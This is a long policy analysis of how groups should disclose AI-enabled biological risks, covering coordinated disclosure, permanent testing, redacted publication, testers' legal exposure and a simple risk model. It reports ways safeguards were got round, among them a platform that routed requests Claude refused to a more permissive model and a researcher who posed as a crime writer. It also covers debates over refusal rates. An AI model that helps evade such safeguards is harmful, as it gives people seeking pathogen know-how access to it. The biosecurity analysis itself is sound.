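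Their two invented scenarios show how much easier this is for software. In one, a company finds that its model is very good at breaking into computer systems. It warns the government, which works with the company to find and fix weak points in vital services, and an enemy's attack a year later has little effect. In the other, somebody improves a freely available biological design tool so that it meaningfully helps with designing pathogens. Governments track the progress but develop countermeasures only gradually, even though the scenario was written to show the system working.

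The proposal is weakest on what should be reported. Many of the experts thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. A company that fears punishment for missing something may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while one that doubts its legal protection may report too little. Outsiders would face the same uncertainty about, for example, whether to report a single alarming transcript, which reveals little about uplift.

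Confidentiality is another concern. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, cites an expert who warned that information is very difficult to control once the government has it, even if it is meant only for people who need to know. A central office would also collect the most dangerous findings in one place, making it an attractive target for spies. A partial answer is to send the office a description of the problem first and the protocol only if it asks.

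IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* later recommended that Congress house the office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency responsible for export controls, and require developers of advanced models to send the bureau their results. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, including Esvelt, 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information more widely, to industry and civil society as well as government. Wider reporting would make it harder for one office to hold back a warning, but would also give more people access to sensitive material.

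### Permanent testers instead of surprise demonstrations

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio would prefer that governments not depend on whoever happens to find a problem. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that policymakers tend to ignore a danger until a release, demonstration or jailbreak surprises them, and then improvise.

Its example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access so that they could strengthen their defences, an approach close to coordinated disclosure. SecureBio calls this a success, but says it happened only because a single company chose to act responsibly. Two months later Anthropic released a model called Fable to the public. Officials feared that people could get past its safeguards and raised this in informal talks. The Commerce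 Department then reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department has since lifted its restrictions.

SecureBio expects a similar scramble over biology to be more dangerous, because officials will find it harder to agree on how much risk a model poses. An AI system that finds a software flaw can exploit it directly, and anyone can see whether the attack worked. In biology, somebody still has to get the materials and do the laboratory work, so the risk grows gradually and there may be no obvious point at which a model becomes dangerous.

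It therefore proposes permanent arrangements for testing. The US government would require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses. Developers would get some protection from lawsuits if they submitted their models for testing and dealt with any problems found. Testers would use the same tests under the same conditions, so that officials could compare models and track changes over time. Companies would withhold advanced biological capabilities from users whose identity they had not verified. Virginia has already ordered a study of a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would certify AI systems.

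A permanent tester could avoid several faults of the private demonstrations. It would state its method, test many models, and record failures as well as successes. It could also report when a new model was no more dangerous than the last one.

A reader commenting on SecureBio's article asked how testers would prove that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. The objection is serious because, in the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with chatbots did no better at the core tasks than novices without them. SecureBio combines several computer-based tests into an index, which has risen steadily. This is good evidence that models' knowledge of biology has improved, but not that novices can use that knowledge. Some newer models also score lower than older ones in the same family because they refuse more questions, so readers need to know whether a low score comes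 from refusals or a lack of knowledge.

SecureBio makes such tests and would probably benefit from a law requiring them. It leaves the most political questions open, including who would declare a model too dangerous and what should happen next. Its own example suggests that surprises have some use, since it credits Mythos with pushing AI hacking to the top of the US policy agenda. Officials may need to see something alarming before they will pay for permanent testers. US Representative Ted Lieu told Politico, in an interview that O'Brien and colleagues quote, that being "scared" of advanced models was not enough for him to legislate and that he needed to know what the harm was.

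### How to publish results without the dangerous parts

Once the right people know about a finding, the group must decide what everyone else may read. Atanda and colleagues offer a procedure, which they designed for RAND's own biosecurity research. The project leader looks for possible information hazards before the work begins, again within about eight weeks of the start, and once more before publication. The leader scores the likelihood of misuse and the harm it would cause from 1 to 5. A grid turns the two scores into one of four recommendations:

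- publish normally
- publish without the method or sensitive data
- share the results only with people who need them
- do not do the research

For example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for harm should go ahead, but RAND should publish the results without the method.

The scores are least reliable for unlikely but grave events, which matter most in biology. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the grid can treat a 0.01 percent chance and a 1 percent chance as the same. If misuse would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. They recommend calculating the risk of such events directly instead of using the grid. A group with a virus protocol would nearly always need to do this, and would have to guess at a probability that nobody knows.

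The procedure also keeps the final decision inside RAND. Managers can consult independent experts but do not have to. Deciding internally is quicker than an outside review and keeps the material secret, but it does little about the unilateralist's curse, because each organisation would still decide alone.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting test results, developed in consultation with 23 experts. It applies to the chemical and biological tests that AI companies describe when they release a model, and consists of 28 questions, some of which are alternatives. Under the standard, a report should identify the exact version of the model, say which safeguards were on, and give the number of test runs. It should explain who marked the answers and how often the markers agreed, and compare the model with people or explain why it does not. It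 should also say what result would have changed the company's conclusion, and describe any notable disagreements about what the results mean.

An outside group could answer most of these questions about its own demonstration. CivAI, for example, would have had to say how many experts checked its virus instructions, what their fields were, and how much they agreed, none of which would help an attacker.

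Some of the questions ask for risky material. For example, STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) asks for a sample test question and the model's answer, and in biology that answer could be dangerous. STREAM suggests leaving such details out of the report, giving them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and printing that party's statement in the report. The public would then have to trust the third party instead of the company.

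They have good reasons for wanting an outsider. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing the drug. An AI company has a similar interest in appearing safe, and an advocacy group has an interest in making AI look dangerous. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three companies' reports with the standard, notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with outside bodies, including national AI safety institutes. A published statement would let the public benefit from that private access.

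STREAM rates only how well a company reports a test, so a company could get full marks by answering every question about a badly designed one. But critics would then have enough information to see what was wrong with the test, unlike the viewers of most demonstrations.

California has put a weaker form of this idea into law. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans but lets them redact the plans for public safety, among other reasons. Developers must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Unlike STREAM's proposal, the law does not require a statement from an outsider who has seen the redacted text.

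### The finder's legal risks

A person who demonstrates a danger in good faith may worry about breaking the law. The US offence that sounds most relevant is in section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code, which covers teaching or demonstrating how to make a weapon of mass destruction. It applies only if the person intends the information to be used in a federal crime of violence, or knows that the particular recipient intends to use it that way. Someone who wants to warn lawmakers has no such intention. Publishing a full protocol is riskier, because a prosecutor might ask why a warning needed that much detail.

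Handling materials is riskier than showing text. Millett warns that acquiring a dangerous biological agent, or part of one such as a controlled gene, could be a crime even if the sole aim is to improve security. He notes that few computer security researchers are prosecuted for their work, but laws against spreading weapons of mass destruction are very different from computer misuse laws. He advises finders to take as few steps as possible towards a real hazard and to leave any laboratory work to professionals in secure surroundings.

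By that standard, Esvelt went rather far with the test tubes for the White House. A photograph and a statement from an official who had inspected them might have been nearly as persuasive, without the need to carry them across Washington.

Millett also says that nobody should test a DNA company's screening without the company's consent. Consent lets the company confirm that the tester means well, and makes it less likely that somebody will mistake the test for a real plot. It also lets both sides agree on confidentiality. Esvelt's test of 38 suppliers had the FBI's approval but not the suppliers' consent. A company that expects a test may screen more carefully than usual, so asking permission would probably have spoiled the result. A rule that requires approval from the police or another independent authority, rather than from the company, would allow realistic tests while keeping most of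 the protection that consent provides.

Confidentiality agreements can also keep a warning from people who need it, as David Relman's did when it stopped him from naming the chatbot he had tested. Before signing one, a tester could ask for an exception that allows reports to a government body if the company does not act. The company might refuse, but the tester would know that before starting work.

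Several proposals would create a safe harbour, or legal protection, for sharing safety information, but they protect different groups. SecureBio's would cover developers that submit their models for testing. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for protecting DNA companies that share information with one another. O'Brien and colleagues come closest to helping independent researchers, because they ask Congress to provide legal clarity for people who report from outside government. The proposals do more for companies, which is odd because an independent researcher who has discovered a dangerous capability is more exposed to legal risk than a large company with its own lawyers.

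### A checklist for a group with a dangerous finding

The advice below assumes that the group has evidence of a dangerous biological capability and has not yet told anyone outside it. The sources largely agree on telling defenders before the public. They disagree most about how long to wait and who should make the final decision.

| Decision | Recommended course | Where the sources disagree |
|---|---|---|
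| Before testing | Look for possible information hazards before work starts, as Atanda and colleagues advise. | Millett wants the consent of the company that makes or runs a screening tool. Esvelt's group relied on FBI approval instead. |
| How far to go | Take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard, according to Millett. | Esvelt obtained physical parts, which made his warning more convincing. |
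| First recipients | Tell the developer and a central coordinator, as O’Brien and colleagues propose. Where no coordinator exists, go to the people who can make the repair, as the Microsoft team did. | An expert cited by Atanda and colleagues warns that information is hard to control once the government has it. |
| Next recipients | Warn other defenders, such as health agencies and DNA suppliers, before the public, according to O’Brien and colleagues. | The Microsoft team included people who could easily have repeated the work. Atanda and colleagues would include only those who need to know. |
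| Payment | Do not make the report conditional on a reward, says Millett, since makers of biosecurity tools have far less money than large software companies. | None of the other proposals addresses this. |
| Waiting time | Allow enough time for a realistic repair. The Microsoft team needed 10 months. | The US cybersecurity agency may publish after 45 days. Millett doubts that any countdown suits a weakness that nobody can patch. |
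| What to withhold | Leave out methods and sensitive data, as Atanda and colleagues suggest for results of intermediate risk, and let vetted researchers apply for them, as Wittmann and colleagues do through IBBIS. | McCaslin and colleagues want an example question and answer unless it is too hazardous. Atanda and colleagues would keep the results of the riskiest completed projects from the public altogether. |
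| Who verifies | Give the withheld details to an independent third party and publish its statement, according to McCaslin and colleagues. | SecureBio prefers permanent testers who use standard tests. Atanda and colleagues leave the final decision with the organisation that did the research. |

A group could set a date for an independent review instead of automatic publication. The company would know it could not delay forever, and the reviewer could extend the wait if the repair was difficult or publication would only help attackers. The group could publish the less hazardous parts earlier, such as how many models complied and how many attempts it took, if the reviewer thought this would not draw attackers to the problem.

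## Does showing the risk inform more than it enables?

People who want the public to see what chatbots can do with biology tend to make four claims: everyone has a stake in preventing an epidemic, publicity makes AI companies fix their products, an attacker could find the information anyway, and officials act when voters care. Even if all four are true, a public demonstration is worthwhile only if it produces a fix or policy that a quieter warning would not, and if that benefit outweighs any help or encouragement the demonstration gives attackers.

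### The public's stake

A man-made epidemic would kill people who had never used a chatbot, so the public clearly has a stake. That is a good reason to tell people about the danger, but an equally good reason not to increase it by giving attackers a virus protocol. If a group in Washington publishes such a protocol to influence Congress, people in Lagos and Jakarta bear part of the added danger, and they cannot vote for the officials the group hopes to persuade.

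Public knowledge also lets voters check whether officials are acting. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* reports that by the end of Joe Biden's presidency, as many as 30 people in the White House worked on biological security. After Donald Trump returned to office, the team shrank quickly, and at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity. Staff who left took with them whatever they had learned in closed briefings, while a published warning would still have been available to their successors. But readers learned about the staff cuts because former officials talked to a reporter, which didn't require showing readers a protocol.

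### Do companies fix what the public sees?

The scientists who shared their chats with The New York Times hoped that public scrutiny would push companies to make safer products. Companies do respond to warnings, but some of the clearest responses followed private warnings. The company that hired David Relman to test its chatbot added safeguards after the test, before the public knew about it. Newsit's *Το ChatGPT μπορεί να δώσει οδηγίες για κατασκευή βιολογικών όπλων*, a Greek summary of an investigation by The Wall Street Journal, mentions that the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models until the company fixed the loopholes in their safeguards.

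Publicity would help most where a company has ignored warnings from its own employees. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, another summary of the Journal's investigation, reports that OpenAI classed GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet the company lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the new rating, but if the account is right, the company had received private warnings and they were not enough.

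Outside pressure can also favour looser safeguards. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, researchers complained in 2026 that the biological limits on Anthropic's most powerful model were too strict, and the company loosened them.

A fix at one company can also send users to another, which is a bigger problem for the argument. In one of the five cases Anthropic published in September 2026, a platform gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developer built a fallback to a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, and one of the platform's software tests failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, and the operator was back within days.

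The fix had some value. In another of the cases, Anthropic's filters limited a researcher to its weakest models, which the company estimates gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. But a campaign that improves one company's product will do less good if users can easily switch. OpenAI said in July that its tests indicated that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, lacked the same protections. Anthropic's research also suggests that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous biological abilities without the safeguards, even when few of those answers concern biology.

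### "It is already on the internet"

Mark Zuckerberg, Google and OpenAI have all responded to alarming examples by saying the information was public. Even if that is true, a person who wants to use public facts still has to find them, assemble them and understand the result, and a chatbot can help with all three.

A non-biological case from Nigeria shows the difference. Members of the militant group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify their motorcycles for jumping, practised a great deal, and then used the motorcycles in a successful attack. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, comments that a reputable book on motocross would probably have helped them too. The information may well have been available, but to use the book, the fighters would have had to think of looking for it, get a copy, find the relevant pages and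 work out how the advice applied to their own machines. A chatbot could spare them most of that work, though they would still have to practise.

Finding information is hard partly because the searcher has to recognise which sources are reliable. A novice who finds ten web pages that contradict one another can't tell which to trust. Anthropic, explaining its concern about biology, wrote that advanced models might serve as "a guide to reliable information", a source of practical knowledge that is otherwise hard to get, and a research assistant. Assembling the information means putting the pieces in a workable order and noticing what is missing. Explaining it means using terms the person understands and answering follow-up questions.

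These steps can matter a lot even when every fact is public. In an invented example, half of novices can find what they need, 40 percent of those can assemble it, and half of those understand the result, so only 10 percent end up with a plan they understand (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). If a chatbot raises each share to 80 percent using only public information, about 51 percent do. That is five times as many people with a plan, though they are still a long way from having a virus.

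The exercise in which students asked chatbots about causing a pandemic involved all three kinds of help. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the chatbots suggested four possible pathogens within an hour, pointed to findings in the scientific literature, identified detailed protocols and explained how to troubleshoot them. Much of this information was public, and the exercise had no comparison group using search engines, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, part of the novices' advantage seemed to come from finding the right paper, which would be real but quite narrow help.

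Pearl thinks reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models for now. That is plausible for a patient reader, because someone has usually checked a good book for errors, while a chatbot can make a mistake at any point. It is less convincing for someone who would never have found the book or would have given up before finishing it.

A transcript can be unsafe to publish even if the facts in it are public, because it gives readers facts that have already been found, assembled and, in large part, explained. How much this helps an attacker depends on whether they could get a chatbot to do the same work for them. If the chatbot's safeguards usually hold, the transcript gives away something most attackers could not easily obtain. If the safeguards are weak, it adds less, though it could still save an attacker some time and a few mistakes.

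### Do officials act when voters care?

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that major changes in how societies dealt with danger came from public pressure, not from experts talking in private. He may be right about history, but the recent American record on AI and biology doesn't fit his account well.

In the best-known private demonstration, Rocco Casagrande took a box of test tubes to a White House meeting in April 2023. RAND writes that the box "sent a powerful message" to security officials and that policymakers have since taken note, citing the US AI Action Plan and the British defence review of 2025. RAND does not say that the box caused either document. Both appeared about two years later, and a White House meeting is unlikely to explain a British defence review.

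The box stayed in the news. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) opened with it 16 months after the meeting. Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, called for stronger biological safeguards. It came only six months after the meeting, so the box is more likely to have had some influence on it. But the White House had many other reasons to write the order, and the timing alone cannot show that the box was one of them.

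The link is clearer for GAO's covert tests. Senator Maggie Hassan, who becomes chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January, announced that one of her first hearings as chair will be about AI risks and ways to improve safety. CBS News reports that she is preparing the hearings after the auditors got attack plans from four chatbots. But Hassan had asked for the audit, so she was already worried, and her power to call the hearings comes from becoming chair, which had nothing to do with the audit. The report benefited her by providing strong material and a good occasion for a hearing, but a hearing is several steps away from a law. The tests also did not involve biology.

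The White House's renewed interest in biodefence during 2026 seems to have had a different cause. Trump's team had concentrated on removing barriers to AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that this began to change in the spring, when new models proved able to hack into computer networks and officials embraced the kind of oversight they had once rejected. Trump signed an executive order on advanced models on 2 June. According to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the order identifies the models of concern by their hacking abilities, sets up a voluntary framework and rules out compulsory licensing. Officials did respond to a demonstrated danger, but that danger was hacking, so their response is not good evidence that the biological demonstrations influenced them.

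OpenAI also recently held a series of private briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies, according to a person familiar with them. The Inquirer cites the briefings as a sign that officials are taking more interest. The briefings may have prompted that interest, or officials may have asked for them because they were already interested.

A Turkish article in DonanımHaber claims that the *Wall Street Journal*'s findings about ChatGPT users gave momentum to AI bills in Congress. One of these bills would require developers to report safety incidents involving biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats to the Commerce Department within seven days. The bill dates from June 2026 and the Journal's investigation from July, so the investigation could have helped the bill advance but could not have inspired it. The article doesn't name any member of Congress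 who changed position.

### Persuading people and informing them

Wilson also ran a small survey to see how easily people change their minds about AI. He had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risks and then say how it had affected them. They spent about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and about 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

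These figures probably overstate the effect. No comparison group read something unrelated, and participants judged how much their own views had changed right after reading. Having just read an alarming text, they could guess which answer the author hoped for. Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family.

Wilson also misreads an effect size of 0.228 as showing that the texts had a moderate effect on concern. That number comes from comparing the four texts with one another, so it measures how much their effects differed and would be close to zero if all four had alarmed people equally. The differences were small enough that chance could explain them. The survey is also weak evidence about demonstrations, since the participants only read texts.

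No experiment or survey of officials backs the claims that presenters make for the Washington sessions. A better study than Wilson's would also distinguish persuading people from informing them, because a misleading demonstration could do very well on Wilson's questions. It could randomly assign people to watch a demonstration, read a one-page summary of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, or read about something else. Everyone would then answer a factual question, such as how many of 100 novices using the chatbots of mid-2025 could complete the core tasks of making a virus. The trial's result was about five in 100. If people who watched the demonstration guessed 60 and the others guessed 20, the demonstration would have made its viewers more worried and less accurate. The study should repeat the question a month later, since alarm can fade quickly. Congressional staff could take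 part, although few offices might agree to it.

### People who asked chatbots about dangerous biology

In three recent cases, people got worrying biological help from chatbots. These cases help show whether the danger is real, but they count as evidence against demonstrations only if a demonstration helped cause them.

The physician arrested in Gujarat over an alleged ricin plot is the only one of these people publicly accused of planning an attack. He never carried one out, and it is unclear whether the chatbot's advice helped him. The published account does not mention a demonstration, and he had little need of one to get the idea, because ricin was notorious long before chatbots.

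The Wall Street Journal's investigation covers many more people in less detail. Pearl reports that hundreds of users around the world asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons in summer 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. People familiar with the matter said experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate". Some were also simple enough for a high school student to follow. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* adds that users sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok.

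OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the police, and US law did not require it to. The company says it reports conversations when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm. It apparently saw no such risk here, which is mildly reassuring if its staff judged well. Some of the users may have been students, novelists or people testing the chatbot's limits. Kevin Esvelt has posed as a crime writer to get answers about spreading viruses, and someone reading his chats without knowing who he was might have found them alarming.

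Nobody has reported that any of these users had seen or read about a demonstration. Those who asked in summer 2025 could not have got the idea from TIME's account of CivAI's app or the transcripts in The New York Times, both published in 2026. Earlier publicity, including the coverage of the White House box, could have influenced some of them. OpenAI might be able to find out by checking whether they mentioned news stories in their chats.

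The people in Anthropic's five cases knew much more biology. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* names chikungunya and bird flu among their research subjects. In another case, Claude gave a reseller's customer substantial help with paperwork, drafting an entire grant application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic describes the people as working scientists and mentions no demonstration. They had their own research programmes, so a public warning about chatbots would hardly have introduced them to the subject.

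| Case | Help from the chatbot | Ability to use it | Evidence of a harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat physician | Advice on his preparations, according to an investigator | Medical training, but no sign that he succeeded | Police accuse him of plotting an attack |
| ChatGPT users | Answers about poisons and biological weapons, some of them accurate | Unknown | Their questions, whose motives nobody has established |
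| Anthropic's five cases | Editing, study design, data analysis and computer-based design | Professional scientists, some with access to laboratories | Unclear, and Anthropic does not assert any |

Neither investigation found hundreds of capable people with bad intentions, though someone who combines the ChatGPT users with Anthropic's scientists will easily imagine them. The ChatGPT users asked the more openly dangerous questions, but nobody knows whether they could have done anything with the answers. Nobody outside knows whether the scientists, who could use what they got, meant harm.

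All three cases weaken the argument that secrecy keeps attackers from thinking of using chatbots, because the people involved thought of it without any known help from a demonstration. But publicity might still draw in others, and the memo attributed to Ayman al-Zawahiri suggests that public warnings can have that effect.

### Putting numbers on the choice

In a simple model, the choice between silence, a closed briefing and a public showing depends on three quantities. The first is *a*, the share by which a showing raises the risk of an attack, for example by giving someone the idea. The second is *q*, the added chance that the showing brings about a protective measure, and the third is *c*, the share of the risk that the measure removes. With probability *q* the risk falls to 1 − *c* of its level, and otherwise it stays the same, so on average the measure multiplies the risk by 1 − *qc*.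 The showing as a whole multiplies the risk by (1 + *a*)(1 − *qc*), and it is better than silence if this product is below 1.

All the numbers in the table are invented. The measure removes 20 percent of the risk in every row.

| Choice | Added risk (*a*) | Added chance of a measure (*q*) | Risk compared with silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Public showing | 2% | 15% | 0.989 |
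| Closed briefing | 0.1% | 10% | 0.981 |
| Public showing that moves officials more | 2% | 20% | 0.979 |
| Redacted publication | 0.5% | 14% | 0.977 |

On the first set of numbers, a public showing is better than silence but worse than a closed briefing. If its chance of producing a measure rises from 15 to 20 percent, it becomes slightly better than the briefing, with the two equal at about 19 percent. Nobody can estimate *q* accurately enough to tell 15 percent from 20, so the model can't determine which is better. It does show that for a public showing to be the better choice, its added benefit over a briefing must outweigh the extra attention it draws from attackers.

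The strength of the measure also matters. If it would remove half the risk instead of a fifth, the original public showing leaves less risk than the briefing (0.944 against 0.951), even with its chance of success still at 15 percent. Publicity is therefore easier to justify when the aim is a strong law that officials would not pass quietly than when it is a small fix.

Protective measures may not last, though, while an idea usually stays public once it is out. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Trump administration cast doubt on the 2024 policy on DNA synthesis screening and told officials to produce a revised version by August 2025. More than a year later, none had appeared. If a measure lasts only half as long as the danger, it removes about 10 percent of the risk overall instead of 20. The risk is then 1.005 with the public demonstration, which is worse than silence, and 0.991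 with the private briefing.

A group can also brief officials first and go public only if the officials do nothing. On the original numbers, this gives about 0.971, better than any row in the table. The calculation assumes that a public demonstration would still have a 15 percent chance of success after the briefing had failed. That may be optimistic, because officials who ignored the briefing could be hard to persuade by any means. If the chance has fallen below about 10 percent, the group would do better to stay quiet.

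### Where the camps disagree

Supporters of closed briefings think publicity adds a lot of risk and little influence. They can point to OpenAI, which hosted more than 50 government experts at its headquarters in July 2025 to discuss using its systems for biological defence. Experts can ask harder questions than a television audience, and an attacker learns little from their visit. But OpenAI decided what to show them, and it has some reason to dwell on biological dangers because it hopes to provide officials with Rosalind, a special version of its model for biological defence.

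Briefings would also work better if officials had already decided what would make them act. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis, not only voluntary safeguards. Officials could agree, for example, that a certain result in a controlled trial would lead to identity checks for anyone using a model's advanced biological features. A private report of that result could then lead to the checks without frightening the public first. In the model, *q* would rise while *a* stayed low.

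Supporters of redacted publication believe that withholding the details removes most of the danger, while publicity still provides most of the influence. GAO, The New York Times and Anthropic all acted on roughly this view. Anthropic hoped its five cases would start a conversation with governments and the rest of the industry. Redacted reports stay on the record after officials leave office, and companies have to answer them in public. But publishers cannot control how others retell the findings.

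Some news coverage of Anthropic's report overstated its findings. The company looked at 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. McPhillips, writing for CNN, described all 35 as potentially concerning. Her article is about biological weapons, but it quotes a line Anthropic wrote about hacking, that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The headline of Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* presents the purpose of the research as settled, although the article quotes Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced".

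Sceptics have reason to complain about exaggeration like this, and some also suspect a commercial motive. A company that warns of its model's dangerous capabilities is also telling customers that the model is powerful. Anthropic concluded from its cases that companies should offer advanced biological features only through trusted-user programmes, which it could run and charge for. The suspicion is fair, but a company can also have a commercial motive to play down the danger. OpenAI would have one if its executives wanted fewer refusals, as The Decoder reported. Readers therefore cannot tell from a company's financial interest alone whether it is exaggerating or understating the danger, and have to look at the tests.

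Many scientists worry more about what frightened officials might do. Some say that the Trump administration's new policy on research that makes pathogens more dangerous is vague and could hinder legitimate work. The model leaves out this harm. If a measure removes 20 percent of the risk but delays vaccines and treatments, and the delay cancels half the benefit, the net effect is the same as removing 10 percent. The public demonstration would again be slightly worse than silence.

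Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, used an AI model called Evo in 2025 to design a virus that kills harmful bacteria. He told The New York Times that the technology has "tremendous upside". He said that Evo's newest version could produce proteins for treating cancer, but might also come up with entirely new toxins. Banning everyone from using Evo would prevent the toxins but also the cancer research, while allowing only vetted scientists to use it might keep most of the benefit. Watching a chatbot list the steps for making a virus would not help lawmakers choose between these rules.
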